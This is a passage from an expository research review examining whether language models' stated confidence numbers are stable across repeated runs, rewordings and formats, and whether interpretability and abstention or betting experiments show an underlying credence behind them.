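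This second test matters for any claim about size. If small models give nearly constant confidence and larger ones distinguish between questions, an experiment could find that run-to-run variation rises with size, even though the larger models' numbers are more informative. An experiment could also find that a larger model is steadier merely because training has taught it to write 95% every time.

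Asking each question once can't separate variation within questions from variation between them, but it does limit how large the first can be. Variance within questions is only part of the total, so the typical within-question standard deviation can't exceed the standard deviation of all the stated confidence scores. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, that upper limit was about 5.2 points for DeepSeek V4 and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5. Few such limits exist for current frontier models, and these apply only to that study's task and settings.

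The limit doesn't show whether DeepSeek V4 gives each question its own fixed number or varies at random by about 5 points around one average. Running the same prompts again would show which, because the test-retest correlation would be close to 1 if the numbers are fixed and close to 0 if they vary at random.

The social-conformity experiment includes a version of this test, because probability theory gives the correct confidence for each case. As the evidence in the medical cases strengthened, the correct probability rose from 67% to 80% to 89%, and the nine models' average stated confidence rose from 66% to 77% to 86%. The models therefore weren't repeating one number, at least when the prompt supplied the probabilities needed to calculate the answer.

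A model can pass both tests, giving steady confidence scores that differ between questions, and still be a poor guide to its own accuracy. In the study of the seventeen-year-old's answer, Claude Fable 5's confidence had a correlation of only 0.12 with whether it was right. The correlation was negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, so they were more confident, on average, when they were wrong.

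### Parameter count, training and reasoning

Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in more than size. They may also be newer, trained on different data, given more instruction tuning or set to reason before answering. Any of these differences could affect steadiness.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, made answers much more consistent in the experiment by Pinhanez and colleagues. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B have the same number of parameters, but at a temperature of 0.3 the tuned version answered 79% of the MMLU-Redux questions consistently and the base version 53%. At a temperature of 1.0, the figures were 50% and 11%. At the lower temperature, the same kind of training raised the figure for IBM's Granite 3.1 8B from 63% to 78%.

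Specialised training can also make answers more consistent. On MedQA, a set of questions from American medical licensing exams, a small Llama-based model trained on medical data gave consistent answers to 96% of the questions, as high as one of the medium models scored on general knowledge. But medical training doesn't always help. BioMistral 7B answered 75% of the questions consistently, compared with 79% for the general model it is based on.

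The Granite models also provide the cleanest comparison of size in that experiment, because two versions belong to the same 3.1 release and neither has instruction tuning. The results at a temperature of 0.3 depend on the test:

| Test | Granite 3.1 2B | Granite 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux | 24% consistent | 63% consistent |
| MedQA | 49% consistent | 40% consistent |

The larger model was much steadier on general knowledge and somewhat less steady on medicine. The models answered only 27% and 35% of the five-option MedQA questions correctly, and much of the smaller model's consistency came from repeating wrong answers. The instruction-tuned versions of both sizes were consistent on 75% of the MedQA questions. Their MMLU-Redux results can't be compared because the published figures for the 2B model are identical to those for a different 8B model, probably because of a copying error.

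Results from an older family of models suggest that both training and size matter. The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes earlier research that gave personality questionnaires to Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when a model answers related items similarly. At 62 billion parameters, alpha was above 0.90 for Flan-PaLM and between −0.55 and 0.67 for PaLM. Reliability also improved with size among Flan-PaLM models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. However, alpha measures agreement between different items, not between repeated runs of one item. A model could pick the middle of the scale for all related items on one run and the top on the next, and still be perfectly consistent within each run.

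The age of a model can matter more than its size, at least for accuracy. In the mathematics test by Karki and colleagues, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 88%, while the older GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion scored 14%. If we compare an old small model with a new large one, we therefore can't attribute the difference to size alone. Newer models aren't always steadier, either. In the survey-respondent experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ICC of 0.79 and its successor Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.73, though the gap is well within the likely error.

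Reasoning may make confidence less steady, since each extra sampled step gives two runs another chance to diverge. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested two versions of Grok 4.20 and found an ICC of 0.87 without reasoning and 0.79 with it. The difference is in the expected direction but again small enough to be chance. If developers add reasoning mainly to their larger models, it could hide a real benefit of size, while better training could make size seem to help when it doesn't.

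An experiment to isolate the effect of parameter count would need several model sizes from one family with similar training, the same questions and settings, and repeated runs with random sampling. The eleven models in Shen's study come close to this. They include five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and all ran on a single laptop. Repeating the same prompts ten times at a temperature of 1 would give the within-question standard deviation for each size and the between-question variation needed to interpret it.

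## Does the number survive a change of wording or scale?

The experiments described so far mostly repeated one prompt. A model can give the same number on every repeat and still give a different one when the question is reworded. For example, a model might always answer 90 when asked "How confident are you?" and 70 when asked "How likely is it that you are right?" The within-question standard deviation is zero for each wording, but 10 points when equal numbers of runs of both are pooled.

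The law of total variance applies here as well, with the wording of the prompt, W, in place of the answer:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | W)] + Var(E[C | W]).

Repeating an identical prompt measures only how much a model's stated confidence varies under the wording the researcher chose, so the prompt must also be reworded to measure variation between wordings.

The effect of wording is hard to isolate. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored. Prompts that look equivalent may also differ in meaning. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, one prompt asks about "your answer" and another asks about "the answer", but the second also presents the answer as the user's, so a difference in stated confidence between the two isn't necessarily a fault.

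### Rewording the question and rewording the request

*Calibration Is Not Enough* defines robustness to prompts as

robustness = 1 − (1/N) Σ_i SD_i,

where SD_i is the standard deviation of the confidences for question i, on a scale from 0 to 1, over several equivalent prompts. A score of 1 means that the wording made no difference. The researchers tested 11 models on 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. They used greedy decoding, so random sampling added nothing to the spread.

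Each model first answered a question and was then asked separately for its confidence. In the main test, the researchers varied only the instruction to answer, using ten versions such as "Answer the question with minimal words". In a further test, they instead used seven versions of the request for confidence. These used three numerical scales (0 to 1, 0% to 100% and 0 to 10), three key terms ("probability", "confidence" and "certainty"), and a list of 13 phrases from "Almost No Chance" to "Almost certain", with or without letters for the options. Average robustness was 0.986 when the instruction to answer changed and 0.913 when the request for confidence changed. The table converts the scores to average standard deviations in percentage points.

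| Question set | Answer request reworded | Confidence request reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.5 | 9.3 |
| PopQA | 1.6 | 10.5 |
| SciQ | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| TriviaQA | 1.5 | 7.9 |
| Average | 1.4 | 8.7 |

The researchers suggest that rewording the answer request had little effect because the answers stayed largely the same, so the model read almost identical text before stating its confidence. The 8.7-point figure is large by comparison. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest values, so the seven confidences for a question must have spanned at least 17 points on average.

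Some of that spread comes from converting phrases into numbers. The researchers counted "Almost certain" as 95%, "Highly Likely" as 90% and "Very Good Chance" as 80%, so no phrase could match a confidence of 100%. A model that gave 100% on all five numerical versions and "Almost certain" on both lists of phrases would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If it chose "Very Good Chance" instead, the standard deviation would be 9.0 points, slightly more than the reported average. Rounding to whole numbers on the scale from 0 to 10 could also add slightly to the spread.

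The smaller figure for the answer request has its own weakness. The researchers excluded any wording that changed the meaning of the answer, which left an average of only 64% of wordings on PopQA. This keeps changes of answer out of the measure, but a question with only one wording left contributes a standard deviation of zero.

An average of 1.4 points can also hide extreme cases. When asked which metal has the symbol Ti, Mistral Large, an open model with 123 billion parameters, gave equivalent answers to all ten wordings but stated 100% confidence after five and 0% after the other five. Repeating any one of these prompts under greedy decoding would have shown almost no variation. If confidence varied this much on 2.8% of questions and not at all on the rest, the average would still be 1.4 points.

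A method that gives nearly the same confidence to every answer can score high on robustness. On PopQA, verbalised confidence had a robustness of 0.98 but a calibration error of 0.61. The researchers therefore also measured sensitivity, which is how much more a method's confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Verbalised confidence scored 0.03 to 0.08 on the four sets, while the probability of the token "True", a form of token-probability confidence, scored 0.18 to 0.28.

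### A number, a label and a bet

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, changed the form of the request much more. They gave five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, 3,000 questions each on facts and mathematics. Each model expressed its confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100;
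- one of five labels, from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA";
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass.

Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues decided that a stable property of the model would need a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between formats. All three correlations were much lower, at 0.126 between numbers and labels, 0.247 between labels and the choice to answer, and −0.069 between numbers and the choice to answer.

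Crowding near the top of the scale accounts for some of this. The models stated 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, or 87%, so their confidence varied little between questions. As with the intraclass correlation, the same amount of error lowers the correlation more when there is less variation between questions. If each format adds an independent error of 3 points, the correlation between two formats is 0.92 when the underlying confidences have a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, but only 0.31 when crowding reduces that standard deviation to 2 points. A low correlation from crowded data therefore can't show how many points a change of format adds or removes.

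Crowding doesn't explain the choices to pass. At a 90% chance of being right, the expected score from answering is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points, and answering is the better choice whenever the chance exceeds two-thirds. Yet the models passed in about 3,500 (26.8%) of the cases where they had stated 90 or more for the same question. Some of these passes may reflect a general tendency to pass, or small models' failure to work out what the scoring rule implied. Even so, the stated number was almost useless for predicting whether one of these models would answer.

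### Two phrasings on larger models

Kale (2025) found much better agreement in *Look It Up*, a study of how models use web search whose revised version reports experiments from August 2026. To check the confidence scores, Kale asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 100 factual questions with two instructions. One was to rate confidence in the answer between 0 and 1, and the other was to accompany the answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.85 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude without web search, and at 0.84 and 0.86 with it.

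With 100 questions, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.78 to 0.90. Chance could easily explain the differences among Kale's four results, but not the gap between them and the results of Ghosh and colleagues.

At least three differences between the studies could explain that gap. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 are far more capable than Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Kale's two instructions used the same scale and nearly the same words, while Ghosh and colleagues compared a number, a label and a bet. Finally, Kale's questions probably produced a wider range of confidences. Without web search, GPT-5 answered 75.5% of the full set of 783 questions correctly with a calibration error of 0.10, so its average confidence was at most about 86%. The same calculation gives a limit of about 81% for Claude.

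Some independent evidence suggests that the format matters. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compared the seven confidence requests within individual models, and the confidences were generally more strongly correlated after a change of scale or key term than after a switch to verbal phrases. But no experiment here tested both kinds of change on small and large models with the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap each difference explains.

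Confidence can also differ more between two phrasings than a correlation of 0.85 may suggest. If confidence has a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the part that the two phrasings don't share has a standard deviation of 25 × √0.15, or about 10 points. That is similar to the 8.7 points in *Calibration Is Not Enough*. Like the test-retest correlation, this correlation would not change if one phrasing lowered every confidence by 10 points.

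### One item at a time or six

The way a prompt presents its items can cause such a shift. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied whether the model judged the two categories together (and in which order) or separately, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it also had to state a confidence from 0% to 100%. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each of the 12 resulting designs, at a temperature of 1.

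All seven models stated lower confidence when the tweets came in batches of six. For offensive language, confidence fell by an average of 6.6 percentage points. The result is slightly less certain for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, because about 10% of its confidence scores were missing or unusable, and most of the missing scores came from batches. Since the shift went the same way in every model, repeating either design more times would not have removed it.

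The labels were also steadier across runs than across designs. Reiter and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Median kappa was 0.91 between runs of one design and 0.76 between designs. The estimated share of offensive tweets had a standard deviation of 0.36 percentage points between runs and 5.6 points between designs. The ratio of these two figures overstates the difference for a single tweet, because random changes largely cancel out over 3,000 tweets while the effects of a design may not. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets that models labelled offensive by 2.3 points.

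Reiter and colleagues then tested whether stated confidence matched the chance that a label would agree with some other judgment. The calibration errors were as follows:

| Comparison | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| The same model in another run of the same design | 0.074 to 0.096 |
| The same model under another design | 0.050 to 0.059 |
| The majority label from human annotators | 0.111 to 0.160 |
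| An individual human annotator | 0.163 to 0.218 |

These figures support their conclusion that confidence tracks a model's own repeated outputs more closely than human labels. They do not show that confidence reflects repeatability better than stability across designs, since the calibration error was smaller across designs. This is possibly because the models' labels matched less often across designs, which brought the rate of agreement closer to their stated confidence. Calibration error also compares average levels, so a low value doesn't show that the least confident labels were the ones that changed. The fall in confidence with batches is better evidence for Reiter and colleagues' view that confidence scores can't replace a comparison between designs.

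### Does a larger model help?

*Calibration Is Not Enough* reports that larger models generally gave more robust verbalised confidence. Among the selected models it examined more closely, those with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less robust to changes in the confidence request, especially when it used the lettered list of phrases. Part of this could come from how small models answer multiple-choice questions. A model that tended to pick the first option would choose "Almost No Chance", which the researchers counted as 2%, whatever confidence it gave on the other scales.

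This comparison has the same weakness as most of the evidence on size. Of the open models above 32 billion parameters (Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B), only Qwen2.5 had similarly trained smaller versions in the comparison. GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published, doesn't fit the trend. Its robustness to changes in the answer request was 0.962, which implies an average standard deviation of 3.8 points, compared with 1.4 for all the models together. But GPT-4o was also more sensitive to differences between answers, with a score of 0.109. A model that uses more of the scale can shift further when the wording changes, so it can get a lower robustness score for giving more informative numbers.

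The tweet experiment gives mixed evidence. Llama 3.1 8B was by far the least consistent model even when the design stayed the same, with kappa between 0.19 and 0.80, while the other six all averaged above 0.79. But kappa here measures the consistency of labels rather than confidence, and larger models also stated lower confidence when the tweets came in batches.

### What one prompt leaves out

The standard deviation across runs of a single prompt usually understates how much a model's confidence in an answer varies, because it leaves out the effect of wording. Suppose that runs of one prompt have a standard deviation of 3 points, and that the averages for different wordings have a standard deviation of 8.7. The total standard deviation is √(3² + 8.7²), or 9.2 points, and run-to-run variation accounts for only 11% of the variance. More runs of the original prompt would give a more precise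 estimate of the 3 points but would not measure the variation between wordings.

Zhu and Griffiths found that larger models varied less, but they asked every model for a number between 0 and 1, so the finding may not hold for other formats. A larger model could give more consistent numbers when a prompt is repeated and still change its number just as much as a smaller one when the scale changes.

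A researcher can measure both the variation due to wording and the variation between runs by running each of several wordings several times with the answer held fixed. The variance of the wordings' averages includes some run-to-run variation, so the researcher subtracts the run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs per wording. For example, if the averages of five wordings with five runs each have a variance of 60, and the run-to-run variance is 9, the estimated variance due to wording is 60 − 9/5 = 58.2, a standard deviation of 7.6 points.

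A company that always uses the same prompt can set its acceptance threshold from runs of that prompt alone. If it later rewords the request, changes the scale or starts sending questions in batches, it needs to test the threshold again.

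## Is there a stable belief behind the number?

A model that gives the same confidence number over many runs may have a stable estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Whether the number expresses a credence, or degree of belief, depends on what a credence is and on what produces the number.

### What would count as a credence

Keeling and Street distinguish two traditions. Mentalists hold that a credence is a real mental state that, together with a person's desires, causes their actions. Behaviourists treat it as a quantity that an observer infers from the person's choices. If someone will pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, a behaviourist assigns them a credence of 0.75 in rain, whatever goes on in their head.

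Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute confidence to language models usually mean it in the mentalist sense. These researchers cite a model's reports and repeated answers, rather than its choices, as evidence. Many of them also want models to be honest about their own confidence, which makes sense only if models have some.

"90%" reports a credence only if the model has an internal state that represents how likely the proposition is, influences what the model does, and produces the number it writes. Keeling and Street consider such states plausible but find the evidence inconclusive. They set aside models' own reports, because a model trained to imitate human text would probably talk about confidence whether or not it had any. They give more weight to experiments in which a small classifier, trained on a model's internal activity, distinguishes true statements from false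 ones better than chance. But they point out that the classifier might be detecting something other than belief, such as desires that happen to correlate with the truth. It might also be detecting beliefs that don't come in degrees.

Even if models have credences, the usual measures may not detect them. A model's stated confidence is sampled, so whether it matches the credence on a given run depends partly on chance. Keeling and Street allow that many runs might reveal the credence indirectly. If nearly all of 100 replies fall between 93% and 97%, and 95% is the most common, a credence of around 95% is a reasonable guess. People may be similar, since someone with a given credence tends to state figures near it.

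However, the user's settings also shape the distribution of replies. Besides temperature, many services offer top-p sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. Take the invented model from earlier, which gives "90" a probability of 50%, "80" 30% and "70" 20%. With p = 1, its numbers have a standard deviation of 7.8 points. With p = 0.7, "70" is excluded and the standard deviation falls to 4.8. With p = 0.4, only "90" remains, although the network hasn't changed. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 and p = 1 as the least arbitrary settings, because they leave the model's learned probabilities unchanged. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why a credence should show up reliably in the distribution.

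Confidence taken from token probabilities avoids the randomness of sampling, but it measures how likely the model is to produce certain words, not its credence in a proposition. Suppose someone asks a model whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The model gives 60% to "Yes", 10% to other ways of agreeing, 20% to "No" and its equivalents, 8% to "Probably" and 2% to unrelated words. The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.60, and adding its synonyms gives 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by the 0.90 total for clear yes-or-no answers gives 0.78. Keeling and Street reject all three rules. The last one ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine that token's probability with the degree of confidence it expresses.

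### From a steady number to a belief

Someone who infers a belief from a steady number relies on several premises:

1. The model states nearly the same number on every run of the prompt.
2. The model itself keeps the number steady, rather than the sampling settings or a coarse scale.
3. The number depends on the particular question and answer.
4. The state behind the number represents how likely the answer is to be right.
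5. The same state guides the model's choices when something depends on the answer.

Repeated runs test only whether the model's stated confidence is steady. Greedy decoding or a low top-p value can make any model look steady, so a researcher also has to check the decoding settings.

A fixed verbal habit can also produce stable confidence figures. A model that writes "90%" after every answer would do so even when the answer is a made-up name.

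A more elaborate habit could make the number depend on the question. A model might write 95 after answers about capital cities and 70 after answers about sport because people write that way, without assessing its answer. Its numbers would be steady from run to run, differ between questions and might correlate with accuracy. A researcher could detect such a habit by changing the answer while keeping the question, or by intervening inside the model.

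### How an unsteady number can hide a steady state

An unsteady number also doesn't show that the model lacks a belief. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. If the prompt is identical and the model writes its confidence straight away, the activations before the first digit are the same on every run, apart from tiny rounding differences, and all the variation comes from the random sampling of tokens.

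In the experiment by Zhu and Griffiths, the models wrote a probability without any reasoning. The smaller models' answers varied more, but their internal state before the first digit should have been just as stable as that of the larger models. Their answers varied more because they spread their probability more widely over the possible numbers.

The spread of a model's stated confidence across runs doesn't reliably indicate whether it has a stable belief. A model might internally represent an 80% chance but write 70, 80 or 90 equally often, giving a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Another might write 80 every time by default, without representing any such probability. An observer who looked only at the spread would wrongly attribute a stable belief to the second model and not to the first.

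When a model reasons first, however, the text before the number changes between runs, and the internal state can change with it. A different number may then reflect a new assessment of the answer or the same assessment reported differently. Researchers can't tell which from the stated numbers alone, so they have begun to study the models' internal states.

### How Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence

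The main internal evidence comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, mostly on trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, and an instruction to choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ended with "Confidence:". The researchers work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest.

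The researchers wanted to know whether the model computes its confidence at the final colon, in response to the request, or has already done so by the line break straight after the answer and retrieves the result later. The model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so at the line break it has not yet processed the request. An assessment found there therefore can't be a response to the request.

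Kumaran and colleagues tested this by changing the model's activations at chosen tokens and in chosen layers, which are the successive stages of processing. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. Three of their experiments bear most directly on the question:

- **Steering.** They averaged the activations for 25 questions that the model rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding this difference at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the final colon.
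- **Patching.** They replaced the answer with an uninformative average, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in layer 25, recovered about 24% of the lost confidence. Restoring them at the next token recovered none.
- **Swapping.** They copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Both shifts went beyond the disturbance that swaps between equally confident questions caused.

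Another experiment used a shorter prompt and blocked the final colon's direct access to other parts of it. Blocking access to the question and answer changed the model's rating in about 10% of cases, no more than blocking access to an irrelevant token did. Blocking access to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases.

These results suggest that Gemma computes its confidence by the time the answer is complete and reads it out later. They also count against a single fixed habit, because the number depends on a state tied to the particular question and answer. They don't rule out the more elaborate habit, since the state at the line break could record how sure people usually sound after an answer of this kind, and the interventions would have the same effects in that case.

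The timing is also less precise than the phrase "as the answer is produced" suggests. In the main experiments Gemma read an answer it had written earlier. Kumaran and colleagues say that reading an answer gives the same activations at the line break as writing it. That holds only if all the preceding text is the same, but the prompt that first produced the answers had the confidence instructions at the start. Steering at the first token of the answer, or at the colon just before it, had no effect. The evidence therefore places the assessment at the end of the answer and shows little about how the model chose it.

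The line break had a similar role in Qwen2.5 7B, although steering had a weaker effect. In Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but disrupting it alone made no difference, possibly because the written reasoning carried the same information. The mechanism evidently doesn't require a very large model. These three models come from different developers, so comparing them can't establish whether the mechanism becomes more reliable with size.

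### Two ratings of the same answer

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the confidence Gemma stated when it first answered each question with the confidence it stated when shown that answer again. The correlation was 0.63, which they describe as moderate consistency across runs.

This correlation reflects the effects of wording and layout rather than run-to-run variation in the sense used here. Gemma was run with greedy decoding, so an identical prompt should have given the same rating almost every time. The first version of the prompt put the confidence instructions at the start and left the model to answer, while the second supplied the answer and put the instructions after it. The correlation is lower than the 0.84 to 0.88 that Kale found between two similar phrasings on larger models.

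If both ratings were equally noisy readings of one fixed state, with independent errors, each would correlate with that state at √0.63, or about 0.79. Under the assumption used earlier for Kale's figures, the part the two ratings didn't share would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, compared with about 10 for Kale's. But the different text before the answer may have changed the state itself, in which case the two ratings measured different states.

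The researchers also asked whether stated confidence simply repeats token-probability confidence. The average log-probability of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the first rating and 8.4% in the second. Six such summaries together, including the least probable token and the variation between tokens, explained 10%. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%. In a separate analysis in the same paper, the researchers found that the line break explained about 75% in total. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but both figures are far above 10%.

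Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question, not only how fluently it wrote the answer. Even with this extra information, stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones less well than the average log-probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus about 0.75). Stated confidence may therefore reflect a real assessment but also much that is unrelated to accuracy.

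### Does the model act on its confidence?

A credence should affect choices as well as reports. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested this with 1,000 four-option trivia questions. GPT-4o first had to answer every question and got 63.7% right. When given the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token-probability confidence from the first round predicted which questions it declined. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

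Verbalised confidence also predicted abstention in all four models in the main analysis, even after the researchers controlled for token-probability confidence. The two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The researchers excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions, so the finding applies to models that use the option to abstain.

The experiment also steered Gemma 3 27B. Its abstention rate fell from 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. This doesn't show that verbalised confidence affects the choice, because the researchers built the steering direction from token probabilities. They contrasted questions on which the best answer was far more probable than abstaining with questions on which the two probabilities were close. The direction therefore already contains some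 of the model's tendency to abstain, so the large effect is less surprising.

In the last part of the experiment, the prompt told the model to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of about 46%. The same prompt had almost no effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. At that threshold, 13 of the 20 made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions. If Gemma has a credence, how much it affects the decision to abstain depends heavily on the prompt's wording.

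### Correctness or commitment?

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared stated confidence with token-probability confidence over a wider range of systems, using seven models, one of which ran both with and without reasoning. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence in a separate step. It later saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

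For each confidence measure, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting whether the model would abstain and another for predicting whether the answer was correct. In the four models that answered without reasoning, confidence stated as a phrase predicted abstention better than correctness, with a median gap of 0.13, compared with 0.02 for token-probability confidence. In the reasoning models, stated confidence predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test, with a median gap of 0.16.

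A gap like this can occur even when stated confidence is an honest estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on half its answers and 60% on the other half, and abstains on all the 60% answers and no others. Its confidence then predicts abstention perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and most of the 60% answers are right. The gap is 0.30 despite the perfect calibration.

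To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of each measure that the other could predict. The table gives the median AUROC of what remained of each measure, for the models without reasoning, with confidence stated as a phrase.

| Remaining part | Predicting correctness | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.69 | 0.63 |

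The part unique to stated confidence was no better than chance at identifying correct answers, but it predicted the model's behaviour. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

One objection is that a mistaken belief could also produce the unique part of confidence shown in the table. If a familiar-sounding name makes a model surer of an answer without making the answer more likely to be true, the model will state a higher number and abstain less often. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate can count as confidence even if it matches the truth poorly. The analysis therefore shows that stated confidence contains something other than evidence of correctness, but doesn't establish whether that is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief.

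The prompts may also have contributed. The model was shown its earlier answer and had to judge it both when stating a confidence and when making a decision, whereas token-probability confidence was measured as the model chose the answer. The stated confidence and the decision could agree more closely for that reason alone.

Experiments on Gemma 4 31B link stated confidence more directly to the decision whether to abstain. A simple classifier using activations from just after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining, predicted that decision with an AUROC of 0.94 but correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran then isolated a direction in the activations specific to stated confidence and independent of token-probability confidence. Steering along it towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because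 the model abstained on only about 15% of questions to begin with.

This is the best evidence so far that one internal state influences both a model's stated confidence and a choice it makes, but it comes from a single model and a single kind of choice. In Gemma 3 27B, the directions for stated confidence and token-probability confidence were too similar for Kumaran to separate their effects.

### Bets against the stated number

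In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found a much weaker connection between confidence and choices. They asked seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely various future events were. They then gave each model an imaginary $100, showed it the probability implied by a prediction market, and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 50%, and against it if the market's probability is 80%.

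No model's bets matched its confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side in a majority of cases. This held for both verbalised confidence and confidence taken from token probabilities.

Deference to the market doesn't easily explain these reversals. A model that states 70% and is given a market price of 50% might revise its estimate to 60%, which is still above the market price. Any weighted average of the two figures stays on the same side of that price, so deferring in this way can justify a smaller bet but not one in the opposite direction.

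Run-to-run variation could explain some of the bets that seem inconsistent with a model's stated confidence. Suppose a model's stable estimate is 60% and the market says 55%, but the model's stated numbers vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 10 points. About 31% of single runs would then give a number below 55, and a bet based on the stable estimate would look inconsistent with that number. But this kind of noise can't make more than half of the bets look wrong, because more than half of the stated numbers would still be on the same side of the market price as the stable estimate.

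Another possibility is that the models misunderstand betting. A model that always backs the outcome it considers more likely would bet on an event it rates at 60% even when the market price implies 80%. Pal and colleagues checked the models' understanding with a market on a fair coin, and six of the seven chose the right side every time. That check wouldn't detect this mistake, because neither side of a fair coin is more likely.

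The bets themselves were fairly consistent. When the researchers changed the goal from maximising money to maximising its logarithm, which discourages large risks, the directions of the bets under the two goals correlated at around 0.90. This consistency could come from a stable credence that the stated number doesn't reflect, as a behaviourist might argue, or from a simple rule such as betting on the market's favourite. Neither consistent bets nor a consistent stated number therefore proves that a model has a belief.

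Other choices followed confidence somewhat better. In one experiment the models could search for an answer, and they generally searched more when their confidence was low. Mistral Small's verbalised confidence, though, had almost no relation to whether it searched. In another experiment, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini defended confident answers and gave up doubtful ones more reliably than the other models, while the two Gemini models were no better at this than the small open models. This second experiment measured confidence using token probabilities and repeated answers instead of verbalised confidence.

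Stronger models were therefore sometimes less consistent. Averaged over the experiments, consistency had a correlation of 0.51 with task performance but only 0.17 with calibration. These figures are rough, because with seven models a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, and nearly all of the separate correlations were smaller.

### Belief, commitment or habit

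The case for a belief is strongest in the Gemma models. They have an internal state tied to the particular answer before anyone asks for a confidence. This state changes the stated number, and in Gemma 4 a related direction also changes a decision. These findings meet several of the conditions for a credence (a degree of belief) and supply part of the mechanism that Keeling and Street found missing in 2024. The betting results count against a full credence, because a credence should guide bets as well as decisions about whether to answer. The behaviour of the small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested also counts against one, because they often declined to answer after stating a confidence of 90 or more.

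If stated confidence reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, that would explain why it predicts abstention so well and bets so poorly. Abstaining and rating an answer both involve deciding whether to commit to something the model has just said, while betting on a future event does not. But the two sets of results come from different models and questions, so the contrast may have other causes. Stated confidence may also be a learned habit of expression, especially in small models that give almost every answer the same number.

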